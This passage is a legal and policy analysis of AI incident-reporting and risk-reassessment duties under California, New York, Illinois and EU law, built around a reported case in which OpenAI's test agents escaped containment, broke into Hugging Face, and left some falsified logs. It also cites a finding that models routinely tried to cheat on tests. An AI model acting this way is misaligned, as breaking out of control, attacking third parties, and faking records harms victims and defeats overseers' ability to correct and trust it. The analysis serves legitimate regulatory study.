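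**Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena mainly doubted that the intrusion showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase that risk somewhat, and they considered an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries to be far from mass casualties. The August findings strengthen the case on this point too, though less, because they are evidence of what the models tend to do when left alone as well as what they can do. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together, while some of their records are false, is more worrying than the event Arnold and Llerena could assess in July.

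But SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how large an increase must be to count as "material". OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test reveal little about the chance of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone arguing for a report could reply that many researchers expect such a disaster to begin with the same behaviour, directed at a different goal. Both arguments are reasonable, and the statute gives a court little help in choosing between them.

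The case for a report was therefore doubtful in July and is now fairly strong on everything except catastrophic risk. If the provision applies, outsiders can't tell when the report was due, because the deadline runs from discovery and OpenAI has not made clear when it discovered the faked logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

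These events would have fit New York's repealed definition of "safety incident" more easily, because it covered models that acted on their own. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of critical harm was remote.

### Whether EU law required a report

None of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act clearly occurred. There are no reports of injury or irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and the known damage to property was limited. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Taking such data might have infringed data protection rules.

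A better basis is the AI Office's view that serious cybersecurity breaches count by themselves. The Office's wording fits this case better than it fits an attack by a customer, because the agents also moved through OpenAI's own research network without permission. The intrusion would therefore count unless a breach must also cause one of the four harms. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office, which Bastians and Herbosch think the law required.

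#### The research exemption

The Act may not have applied to the test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol's role if that model was already on sale in the EU.

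Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, he also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. That is a natural reading of the text, because a company usually puts a product into service deliberately, and OpenAI had decided not to put this agent into service.

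An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having the rule the official described, but it doesn't show that the Act contains it.

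The Commission also has a textual argument. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as something a provider does outside a laboratory to gather data. This implies that the provider plans to test there, but OpenAI had planned to keep the agents contained.

The Commission also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. If so, the duty already applies during testing, whether or not anything escapes. That is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's statement, unless the official was describing when the Commission chooses to enforce the duties rather than when they begin. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus,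 partly because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

### The Commission's inquiries

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient. It then sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

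The requests can have legal consequences even if the incidents turn out to be exempt. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can by itself lead to a fine.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

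An investigation might never settle whether OpenAI had to report the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and the duty to assess risk is separate from the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore fine OpenAI for poor risk assessment without deciding whether hacking another company is a serious incident.

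The Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, and the anonymous official linked enforcement to an effect on the EU market. Neither point is a legal ruling, but both suggest that the Commission thinks a connection to the EU matters, at least for a model that the provider has not released. This slightly weakens the case that providers must report harm that occurs wholly outside the EU.

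### The same attack by a customer

Suppose a customer had used one of OpenAI's released models to break into Hugging Face and done the same damage. In California, the case for reporting it would be weaker than it was for OpenAI's own agents. The damage would still be far below $1 billion, and several facts that made the real incident arguably reportable would be absent. A model that attacks the company its user chose has not escaped control, and it need not deceive its developer to carry out the attack. If the customer approved each major step, the attack probably wouldn't count as conducted without meaningful human oversight.

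KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. He said "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", probably a federal crime, and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. So the intrusion would be more serious under criminal law if a hostile human were behind it, but the developer would have less reason to report it under SB 53.

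Snow did not say that hacking is never reportable, and the case would be different if a customer used an agent and caused deaths or enormous losses. But most known campaigns that used AI models have caused damage much closer to Hugging Face's than to $1 billion. A developer that discovered one could now cite Cal OES's answer to justify not reporting it.

In the EU, the research exemption matters only for unreleased models, and customers can generally use only released ones. (An outside tester who abused early access might be an exception.) The provider would therefore lack a defence that OpenAI has in the real case. But nobody would have broken into the provider's own network, so the duty to report would depend on whether the rule on breaches also covers attacks on third parties.

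Like most victims, Hugging Face could report the attack but not which model was behind it. Without a reporting duty on the developer, the state would learn of the model's role only if the developer chose to disclose it or the police identified the model.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it would define as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants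 stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI's definition requires no injury and no minimum loss, a large change from current law. But the proposal is mainly about monitoring models that are still in development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the proposal as going beyond reporting. As described, it would do nothing about a customer who uses a released model for the same kind of break-in. The word "could" also needs some limit, since any model that does well on a hacking test has shown that it could get past someone's security.

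Arnold and Llerena would go further and make the theft of a model and loss of control reportable even when no harm follows. They also want reporting to cover models that companies use only internally, which are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. Agencies would have the power to refine the rules as the technology changes and to investigate after receiving a report. The proposal that matters most for misuse is their broader test of whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, because it does not depend on who directed the model.

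In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the problem partly as one of implementation. They expect incidents like these to become more frequent and more consequential, and say that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its oversight for years. Michael Chen, one of the paper's writers, has since joined Cal OES, so this advice may reach the agency directly. However, better triage doesn't help when an incident goes unreported because the law doesn't require a report.

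State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 probably did come closer than SB 53, because it listed a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, among its safety incidents. But it too required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about remoteness. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but thought there was more work to do.

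The table compares how the current law and the main proposals would treat the real event and a similar attack by a customer.

| Rule | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | A customer directs the same attack with a released model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No report, according to Cal OES, though deception is arguable | No report |
| SB 53, with loss of control reportable without harm | Report | No report |
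| OpenAI's August 2026 proposal | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Arnold and Llerena's broader test | Report | Report if the attack revealed new capabilities or a failure of safeguards |
| EU AI Act, if any serious breach involving the model counts | Report, unless the research exemption applies | Report |

Most of the proposals respond to the July incident, so they focus on models that act without instructions. A legislature could adopt several of them without learning anything about customers who use released models to hack companies.

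#### Cost and volume

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal would increase costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. In 2025, when OpenAI wanted fewer state rules, it also warned that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. OpenAI's new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research.

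That is a fair objection to a duty to monitor every training run, but a much weaker one to a duty to report what a company already knows. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its fines, so Kimura's concern depends largely on lawmakers later extending the rules to smaller companies. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

The wrong reporting trigger could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. A duty to report every deceptive act in testing would overwhelm the agency with minor cases. A duty to report only when a model enters someone else's systems would produce far fewer reports, and a company could apply it without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It would also cover customers' attacks if the law did not require the model to be acting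 alone.

#### Confidentiality

A report on an event like this one might describe an unreleased model or an unfixed weakness in another company's software. The victim also has an interest in what the report contains, because the developer would be telling the government how someone got into the victim's systems.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but Cal OES or the Attorney General may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and should consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity when doing so (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company may worry that each additional recipient could leak the report. Arnold and Llerena see such sharing as much of the reason to collect reports, since a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on a threat to national security. They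 also suggest agreements that would let the AI Office share what it receives with the United States.

OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. In September it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events, according to Euronews (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding the current laws would be more durable. A framework for misalignment would also not cover cases in which a model does what a criminal asks.

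### Whether any bill has passed

No bill widening SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears to have become law by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported at the time that it was unclear whether the changes could pass before the session ended. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but did not commit to a particular change. Any amendment would now need a new bill in the newly elected legislature, which first meets on 7 December.

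The attack prompted a bipartisan proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), the act would give the Department of Homeland Security power to shut down or throttle dangerous models. The department would need to learn of a dangerous model early to use that power in time, but no federal law yet requires developers to notify it.

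## Reporting deadlines and report contents compared

Once an event meets one of the legal definitions, the developer has between 24 hours and 15 days to report it to a government, depending on the law and the kind of harm. The EU limits in days come from the European Commission's text of the Code of Practice. The state limits come from the statutes, as given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), CounselStack's copy of the California law, and the Illinois General Assembly's text.

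| Law | Event | Time limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
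| EU Code | Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The company files its initial report |
| EU Code | Final report | 60 days | The company resolves the incident |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
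| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The company discovers that danger |

Only the phrase "without undue delay" binds a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta. The AI Office would probably still measure such a provider against the Code's limits, partly because Article 73 sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems. A non-signatory could most easily dispute the five-day limit for breaches, which has no counterpart in Article 73. Signatories also have some leeway, because the Code's limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances" and the Code does not define that exception.

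The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. Calling the police probably does not replace the later report, because the two duties have different recipients and a developer can easily comply with both. A developer might argue otherwise in California and New York, which make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Illinois avoids that argument by stating the rule separately. No state's rule covers an attack that someone is still planning.

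### Suspicion and slow investigations

Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to require a report, but the deadline is counted from when the company learned that its model was involved at all. A company that spends the first week deciding whether it has a reasonable suspicion has therefore used much of its reporting time.

This rule works badly when the harm comes after the company learns of the misuse. A company might learn in January that a hacker used its model against a hospital, and in March that a patient died as a result. Read literally, the rule starts the ten-day limit for reporting a death in January, so the limit would have expired before the patient died. The AI Office would presumably count from the day the company learned of the death, but the Code does not say so.

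California's law doesn't mention suspicion. The better reading is that a developer has "discovered" an incident once it knows the main facts, even if its lawyers are still deciding whether those facts meet the legal definition. A developer could argue that discovery requires confirming every element of the definition, including the size of the harm and how much the model contributed, but then a slower investigation or legal review would give it more time to report.

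New York and Illinois leave less room for delay. The clock starts when a company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if the company hasn't drawn that conclusion itself. Their test also allows for uncertainty about the harm, so a developer that reasonably believes more than 50 people have been badly hurt must report before the count is confirmed, whereas the Code allows for suspicion only about causation.

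New York's law gives developers 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from learning the facts, without specifying that the earlier date governs, so a developer could claim the later one. Illinois removed the reference to a determination, and a company that has to report there on the earlier date gains little from claiming the later one in New York.

Suppose a nerve agent kills a hundred people in a European city. On 1 March 2027, police tell the developer that the attacker used its model. On 8 March, reviewers find that the model gave expert-level help that was not publicly available. On 20 April, the company's lawyers conclude that the attack was a critical safety incident. The Code's deadline for reporting a death is 11 March. The Illinois deadline is the same day, 72 hours after the reviewers' finding. New York's is also 11 March, unless the company can rely on the lawyers' determination.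 In California, the report is due on 23 March if the company discovered the incident on 8 March, or on 5 May if it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached their conclusion.

None of these provisions specifies whose knowledge counts. US law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so the deadline could start running when a reviewer learns of an incident, even if the reviewer does not know that a reporting duty exists. DWT advises companies to ensure their internal processes can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline.

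### An attack on a power grid, date by date

Suppose a criminal starts an AI agent and leaves it to attack a power grid in the EU. The agent destroys transformers that will take years to replace, and more than 50 people die. At 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns that its frontier model carried out the attack. The developer already knows the death toll, and some hospitals are still without power. It has signed the Code, and all three state laws apply to it. The state definitions do not restrict where the harm occurs.

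In the last column of the table, the agent still attacks the grid, but the operator has restored power before the developer learns that its model was involved. The damage comes to a few million dollars, and one patient has died.

| Due date | Duty after more than 50 deaths | After one death, with power restored |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | 24-hour notice to a suitable authority (all three states) | No longer required |
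| Wednesday 3 March | EU initial report, under the limit for critical infrastructure | No longer required by this date |
| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | Reports to New York and Illinois | Not required on the narrow reading |
| Saturday 6 March, or Monday 8 March if weekends extend the period | EU limit for a serious cybersecurity breach | Still applies, and becomes the first EU deadline |
| Thursday 11 March | EU limit for a death | Still applies |
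| Tuesday 16 March | Report to California | Not required on the narrow reading |

After the larger attack, the company can file a single initial report in the EU, due on 3 March, that also covers the breach and the deaths. If the company files it that day and the incident remains unresolved, the first update is due by 31 March. If the company resolves the incident on 3 June, the final report is due on 2 August.

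#### How the EU counts days

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the EU's general rules for time limits. A period in days starts the day after the event that triggers it and ends with the last hour of its final day. The two days after Monday 1 March are therefore Tuesday and Wednesday, and the company has until midnight at the end of Wednesday, not 10:00 that day. If midnight means midnight in Brussels, a company in San Francisco has until three on Wednesday afternoon.

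If a period in days ends on a weekend or public holiday, it continues to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must also include at least two working days. If the company learned of its model's part at 10:00 on Friday 5 March instead, the two days would end on Sunday. The weekend rule would move the EU deadline to Monday, and the working-day rule would move it to Tuesday 9 March. New York's 72 hours would expire at 10:00 on Monday, so its report would be due before the EU's.

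It is doubtful that a company can rely on these extensions, because the regulation applies to acts of the Council or the Commission, and the Code is a voluntary document written by independent experts. The AI Office may well count days in the usual EU way, but a company facing a two-day limit would be safer filing on Sunday.

#### What disappears after a single death

Under the narrow reading of the state laws, one death and a few million dollars of damage are too little harm to trigger any state duty. Under the wide reading, the ordinary reports to all three states would still be due if the attack could foreseeably have killed more than 50 people, which is plausible for an attack on a power grid. The 24-hour notice would not be required, because nobody is in imminent danger once the power is back.

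If no one had directed the agent at the grid and it had escaped its developer's control, the ordinary state deadlines would apply again. All three states treat loss of control that causes even one death as a critical safety incident.

In the EU, the two-day limit no longer applies because the disruption was reversible, but the limits for a breach and a death still do. If the death had involved no hacking, as in a stabbing planned with a chatbot's help, the table's only remaining deadline would be 11 March.

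### What a report must contain

The state laws require very little information. California and New York each list four items for their reporting systems. Illinois lists the same four for its system but does not require a developer's report to include the fourth, whether the incident involved internal use. The Code lists nine items, the first seven of which belong in the initial report.

| Information | EU Code | State laws |
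|---|---|---|
| When the incident happened | Initial report, with start and end dates | Yes |
| The harm and who suffered it | Initial report | Not listed separately |
| The chain of events | Initial report | A "short and plain statement" describing the incident |
| The model involved | Initial report | Not listed separately |
| Available material showing the model's involvement | Initial report | No |
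| What the company has done or plans to do | Initial report | No |
| What the company recommends that authorities do | Initial report | No |
| Root cause, including the user's inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed | Later report | No |
| Connected patterns, such as data on near misses | Later report | No |
| Why the event meets the legal definition | No | Yes |
| Whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model | No | Yes |

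The short list of contents required by state law suits a 72-hour deadline because a company can complete it before it understands what went wrong, but it is poorly suited to learning from misuse. After the grid attack, a developer could give the date, the number of deaths and a one-paragraph plain description without explaining how the criminal got past its safeguards. New York's office could probably require more through its rules.

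The Code's root cause analysis would fill this gap by showing whether a classifier missed the request or the criminal disguised it. Data on near misses could show whether other users had tried the same thing. A company may not know all of this in the first few days, so the Code requires signatories to provide information only "to the best of their knowledge" and lets them record what information they do not yet have.

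Fixing the model quickly can destroy some of the evidence. Article 73 forbids providers of high-risk systems from altering the system during an investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless they have first told the authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance gives software updates and modified log files as examples of changes to consider. The Code has no such ban, but it requires signatories to keep the relevant information they gather for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later.

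Unlike the Code, the states require a report to explain why the event legally qualifies, which may discourage cautious companies from reporting doubtful cases. A developer that thinks an attack probably falls outside the definition would have to argue in writing that it falls inside.

#### The Commission's template

The Commission's template for general-purpose models follows the information in the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. But act legal observed that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The separate draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has that field, along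 with fields for when the provider detected the incident and when it became aware that the incident was reportable.

The deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, but neither the Code's nine required items nor the states' four include that date. Both require the date of the incident instead, so a regulator can't tell from the required information alone whether a report is late and would have to ask the company.

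The Commission has not disclosed when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". Hennis cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

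### Corrections and updates

All three states let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, but none requires it to. A company could report the grid attack to New York on 4 March, discover the cause in April and never tell the state. A signatory to the Code would have to include the cause in an update or, at the latest, its final report.

The Code also lets a company cover similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident. This would suit an extortion campaign with many victims, where separate reports would mostly repeat one another. The state laws have no equivalent rule, and it is unclear whether they would allow a combined report.

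### Who can see the reports

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. In the EU, the Code's recitals refer to the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act, and signatories may redact information where other EU law requires it. The state exemptions do not expressly prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over a report in a lawsuit, so a company may still word its reports cautiously.

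Officials in California and Illinois can pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", a broader category that could include other states, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Before sharing a report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks of doing so, while those in New York "may" consider them. However, New York's law expressly keeps a report exempt from the state's public records law after the office shares it.

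EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies that office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. In the grid example, California could receive the New York report through such a channel 12 days before the California report was due.

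### What governments will publish

Each state must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents its officials have reviewed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, schedules one for every year to 2038. New York's reports begin on 1 January 2028, and the first from Illinois is due by 1 January 2029. The agencies must send these reports to the governor and the legislature or its leaders, but the statutes do not expressly require the agencies to publish them online.

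Johnson (2025) pointed out in CalMatters that anonymity means the public will not learn which models were involved. Anonymity may also work poorly with so few cases. If only one incident in a year killed more than 50 people, people would probably recognise it even after Cal OES removed the names. If there were no such incidents, the report might contain little more than a zero, and readers could not tell how much serious misuse fell below the threshold. The New York and Illinois reports must also include any recommended changes to those states' laws, so their agencies could use a year without incidents to argue for a wider definition.

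In the EU, neither Article 55 nor the Code contains an equivalent commitment. The Code's public transparency provisions cover summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports. Unless the AI Office publishes more, the public will depend on companies' announcements and what the Commission's spokespeople are willing to confirm.

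## When detected misuse obliges a company to reassess risk

A company may have to reconsider whether its model is safe enough after detecting misuse that no law requires it to report. The EU's Code of Practice sets out when signatories must do this, and it covers misuse that hurt nobody. California and New York let each large developer write its own rule for when to reassess, and they penalise developers that break their own rules.

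A new risk assessment can have more serious consequences for a company than an incident report. Under the European Commission's text of the Code, a signatory may keep a model on the market only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. If a reassessment finds that they are not, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", strengthen its safeguards and assess the risks again.

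### What the Code requires after release

Measure 1.2 commits signatories to assess each model's systemic risks "continuously" by running quick tests at trigger points they choose, monitoring the model after release and taking account of serious incidents. Depending on the results, they widen the assessment or carry out a full one. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider near misses, which Measure 1.2 does not mention, when identifying the risks a model could pose.

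Under Measure 3.5, monitoring should help the company judge whether a risk might no longer be acceptable and whether to update its Model Report. The Model Report is the document in which a signatory describes a model to the AI Office and justifies releasing it. The suggested monitoring methods include tracking breaches of the usage rules, so a company would struggle to meet this commitment if its account-banning team never talked to its risk assessors.

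In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before release and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate, so a signatory that detects misuse involving a pathogen need not redo its analysis of cyberattacks.

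For misuse, the most important trigger is Measure 7.6, which requires an update when a signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The measure's examples include a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents and near misses "involving the model or a similar model".

Companies partly control another trigger for reassessment. Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. Suppose a company justified a release by arguing that its classifier stops nearly all dangerous requests about pathogens, and listed a reliable way around the classifier as one of these conditions. If users start sharing such a method, the company has to reassess the model.

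Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check their Safety and Security Framework, which sets out their general procedures for managing systemic risk across their models. At least every 12 months, they must check whether the procedures are adequate and whether they have followed them. They must check sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the procedures' adequacy or their own compliance. Serious incidents and near misses are grounds for an early check if they are "likely to indicate" that at least one model's risks are unacceptable. Signatories must also check early if safeguards have become much less effective, even without an incident.

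| Duty under the Code | How near misses count | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous assessment (Measures 1.2 and 3.5) | As part of what monitoring finds | None, because the duty is ongoing |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | If they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds, with any update "without undue delay" afterwards |
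| Model Report update and full assessment (Measure 7.6) | As an example of grounds, with no further condition | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds |

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has only the AI Act's general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office could still use the Code's triggers as a benchmark for what that duty requires.

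### Whether every near miss counts

Measure 1.3 counts near misses only if they are likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. Measure 7.6 has no such condition, even though a full assessment is usually much more work than a review of procedures. Read literally, Measure 7.6 would require a new assessment after every near miss.

The drafters can hardly have meant that. One death is enough for a serious incident, so a user who plans a stabbing with a chatbot's help and is arrested on the way has probably caused a near miss. But the case is little evidence about systemic risk, which concerns large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The four systemic risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could record many foiled stabbings without learning anything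 new about these risks. Near misses are also only examples of grounds for believing that the justification no longer holds, so one with no bearing on the justification should not count.

The literal reading still has some support. The drafters included a condition in Measure 1.3 and left it out of Measure 7.6, and companies can reuse earlier work, which makes a new assessment less burdensome than it sounds. A sensible middle position is that a near miss obliges the company to ask whether its justification still holds, but not always to redo the assessment. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A company that decides a near miss changes nothing should therefore be able to show when and why it decided that.

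The uncertainty gives companies a reason to classify few events as near misses. Signatories set that threshold themselves, so a narrow internal definition could greatly reduce how often the question arises.

### How much evidence is enough

"Reasonable grounds" require less than proof. The duty to reassess can apply even if the company cannot show that anyone was hurt or that the user could have succeeded. The company also cannot avoid the duty by failing to look for evidence, because Measure 3.5 requires it to gather the relevant information.

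How much the evidence matters depends on what the company assumed at release. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for users getting past safeguards. If a company assumed that one determined user in a thousand would get dangerous help, and monitoring finds about that rate, its justification still holds. If one in twenty succeeds, the justification probably no longer holds. Two companies could therefore detect the same misuse, but only one would have to reassess its model.

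The evidence can also come from another company's model. Under the Code, a model is "similar" if the signatory assumes, from public or private information, that its capabilities, tendencies and features are materially the same as those of the signatory's own model. The duty to reassess is therefore broader than the reporting duty, which covers only incidents involving the provider's own model. For example, when Anthropic described the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, other signatories with comparable coding agents had a reason to check whether their own justifications still held.

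### How long a reassessment can take

The Code sets no limit in days for completing an assessment prompted by misuse. Signatories must give the AI Office access to an updated Model Report within five business days of the update being "confirmed". An update is confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require.

Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 March 2027 that dozens of users have got past its biology filter. It fixes the filter within a week, finishes the assessment in May and approves the update on Thursday 3 June. The AI Office must have access by 10 June, more than three months after the discovery. It is arguable whether that is a "reasonable amount of time", and the company could fairly say it dealt with the immediate danger in the first week.

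As a backstop, signatories must update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. This backstop can fail in misuse cases because criminals can find new uses for an unchanged model. The company could then skip the regular update, and would reassess the risk only if it judged that the first paragraph of Measure 7.6 required it.

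The AI Office can also learn from an update about misuse that the company never had to report as an incident. The update must include a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, and the company can redact it only where national security laws require. If a near miss prompted the update, the near miss should appear in the changelog.

### What California and New York leave to the developer

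*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not list any kind of misuse after which a developer must reassess a model. It requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover ten subjects. These include how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it revisits and updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates".

Neither requirement does much to make a company reassess risk after misuse that has caused no harm. The update criteria concern when a developer rewrites its framework, not when it tests a model again, and the word "any" suggests that a developer might have no criteria. An incident nearly always has to involve harm to count as a critical safety incident, so the second requirement doesn't cover an ordinary near miss.

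SB 53's other rules on risk assessments do not require a company to reassess risk when it detects misuse. A large developer must publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but misuse of an existing model does not count as a modification. It must also send Cal OES summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, every three months by default, but these cover only the company's internal use of its models. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

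The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats these subjects and intervals. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. From January 2027, a framework that barely mentions updates would be somewhat harder to defend in New York than in California.

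Both states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, with the same maximum fines as for failing to report an incident. This discourages precise promises. A developer that promises to retest a model within 14 days of any serious safeguard failure risks a penalty if it misses the deadline, whereas a promise to consider retesting "where appropriate" is hard to break. A state could argue that a very vague framework is not a "compliant document", a violation that carries the same penalty, but neither statute specifies how precise a framework must be.

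### What three companies have promised

None of the policies that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2026 promises a new assessment whenever the company detects serious misuse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closest because it follows much of Measure 7.6. It is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will update the Model Report "as appropriate" after a systemic risk assessment if something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. The framework's examples of this include "a serious incident" but not a near miss.

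That omission may not matter much in the EU. The examples are not exhaustive, the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may go further, and OpenAI is committed to the Code's wording as a signatory. The omission matters more in California, because the published framework is the one the state can enforce.

OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests if it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not specify who decides whether an incident has undermined the case for a particular model.

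It is unclear whether California could penalise OpenAI for failing to update an EU Model Report. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and does not exclude promises made because of foreign law. OpenAI could reply that its promise to update the report covers only models subject to the AI Act and was never meant to be part of its duties under Californian law.

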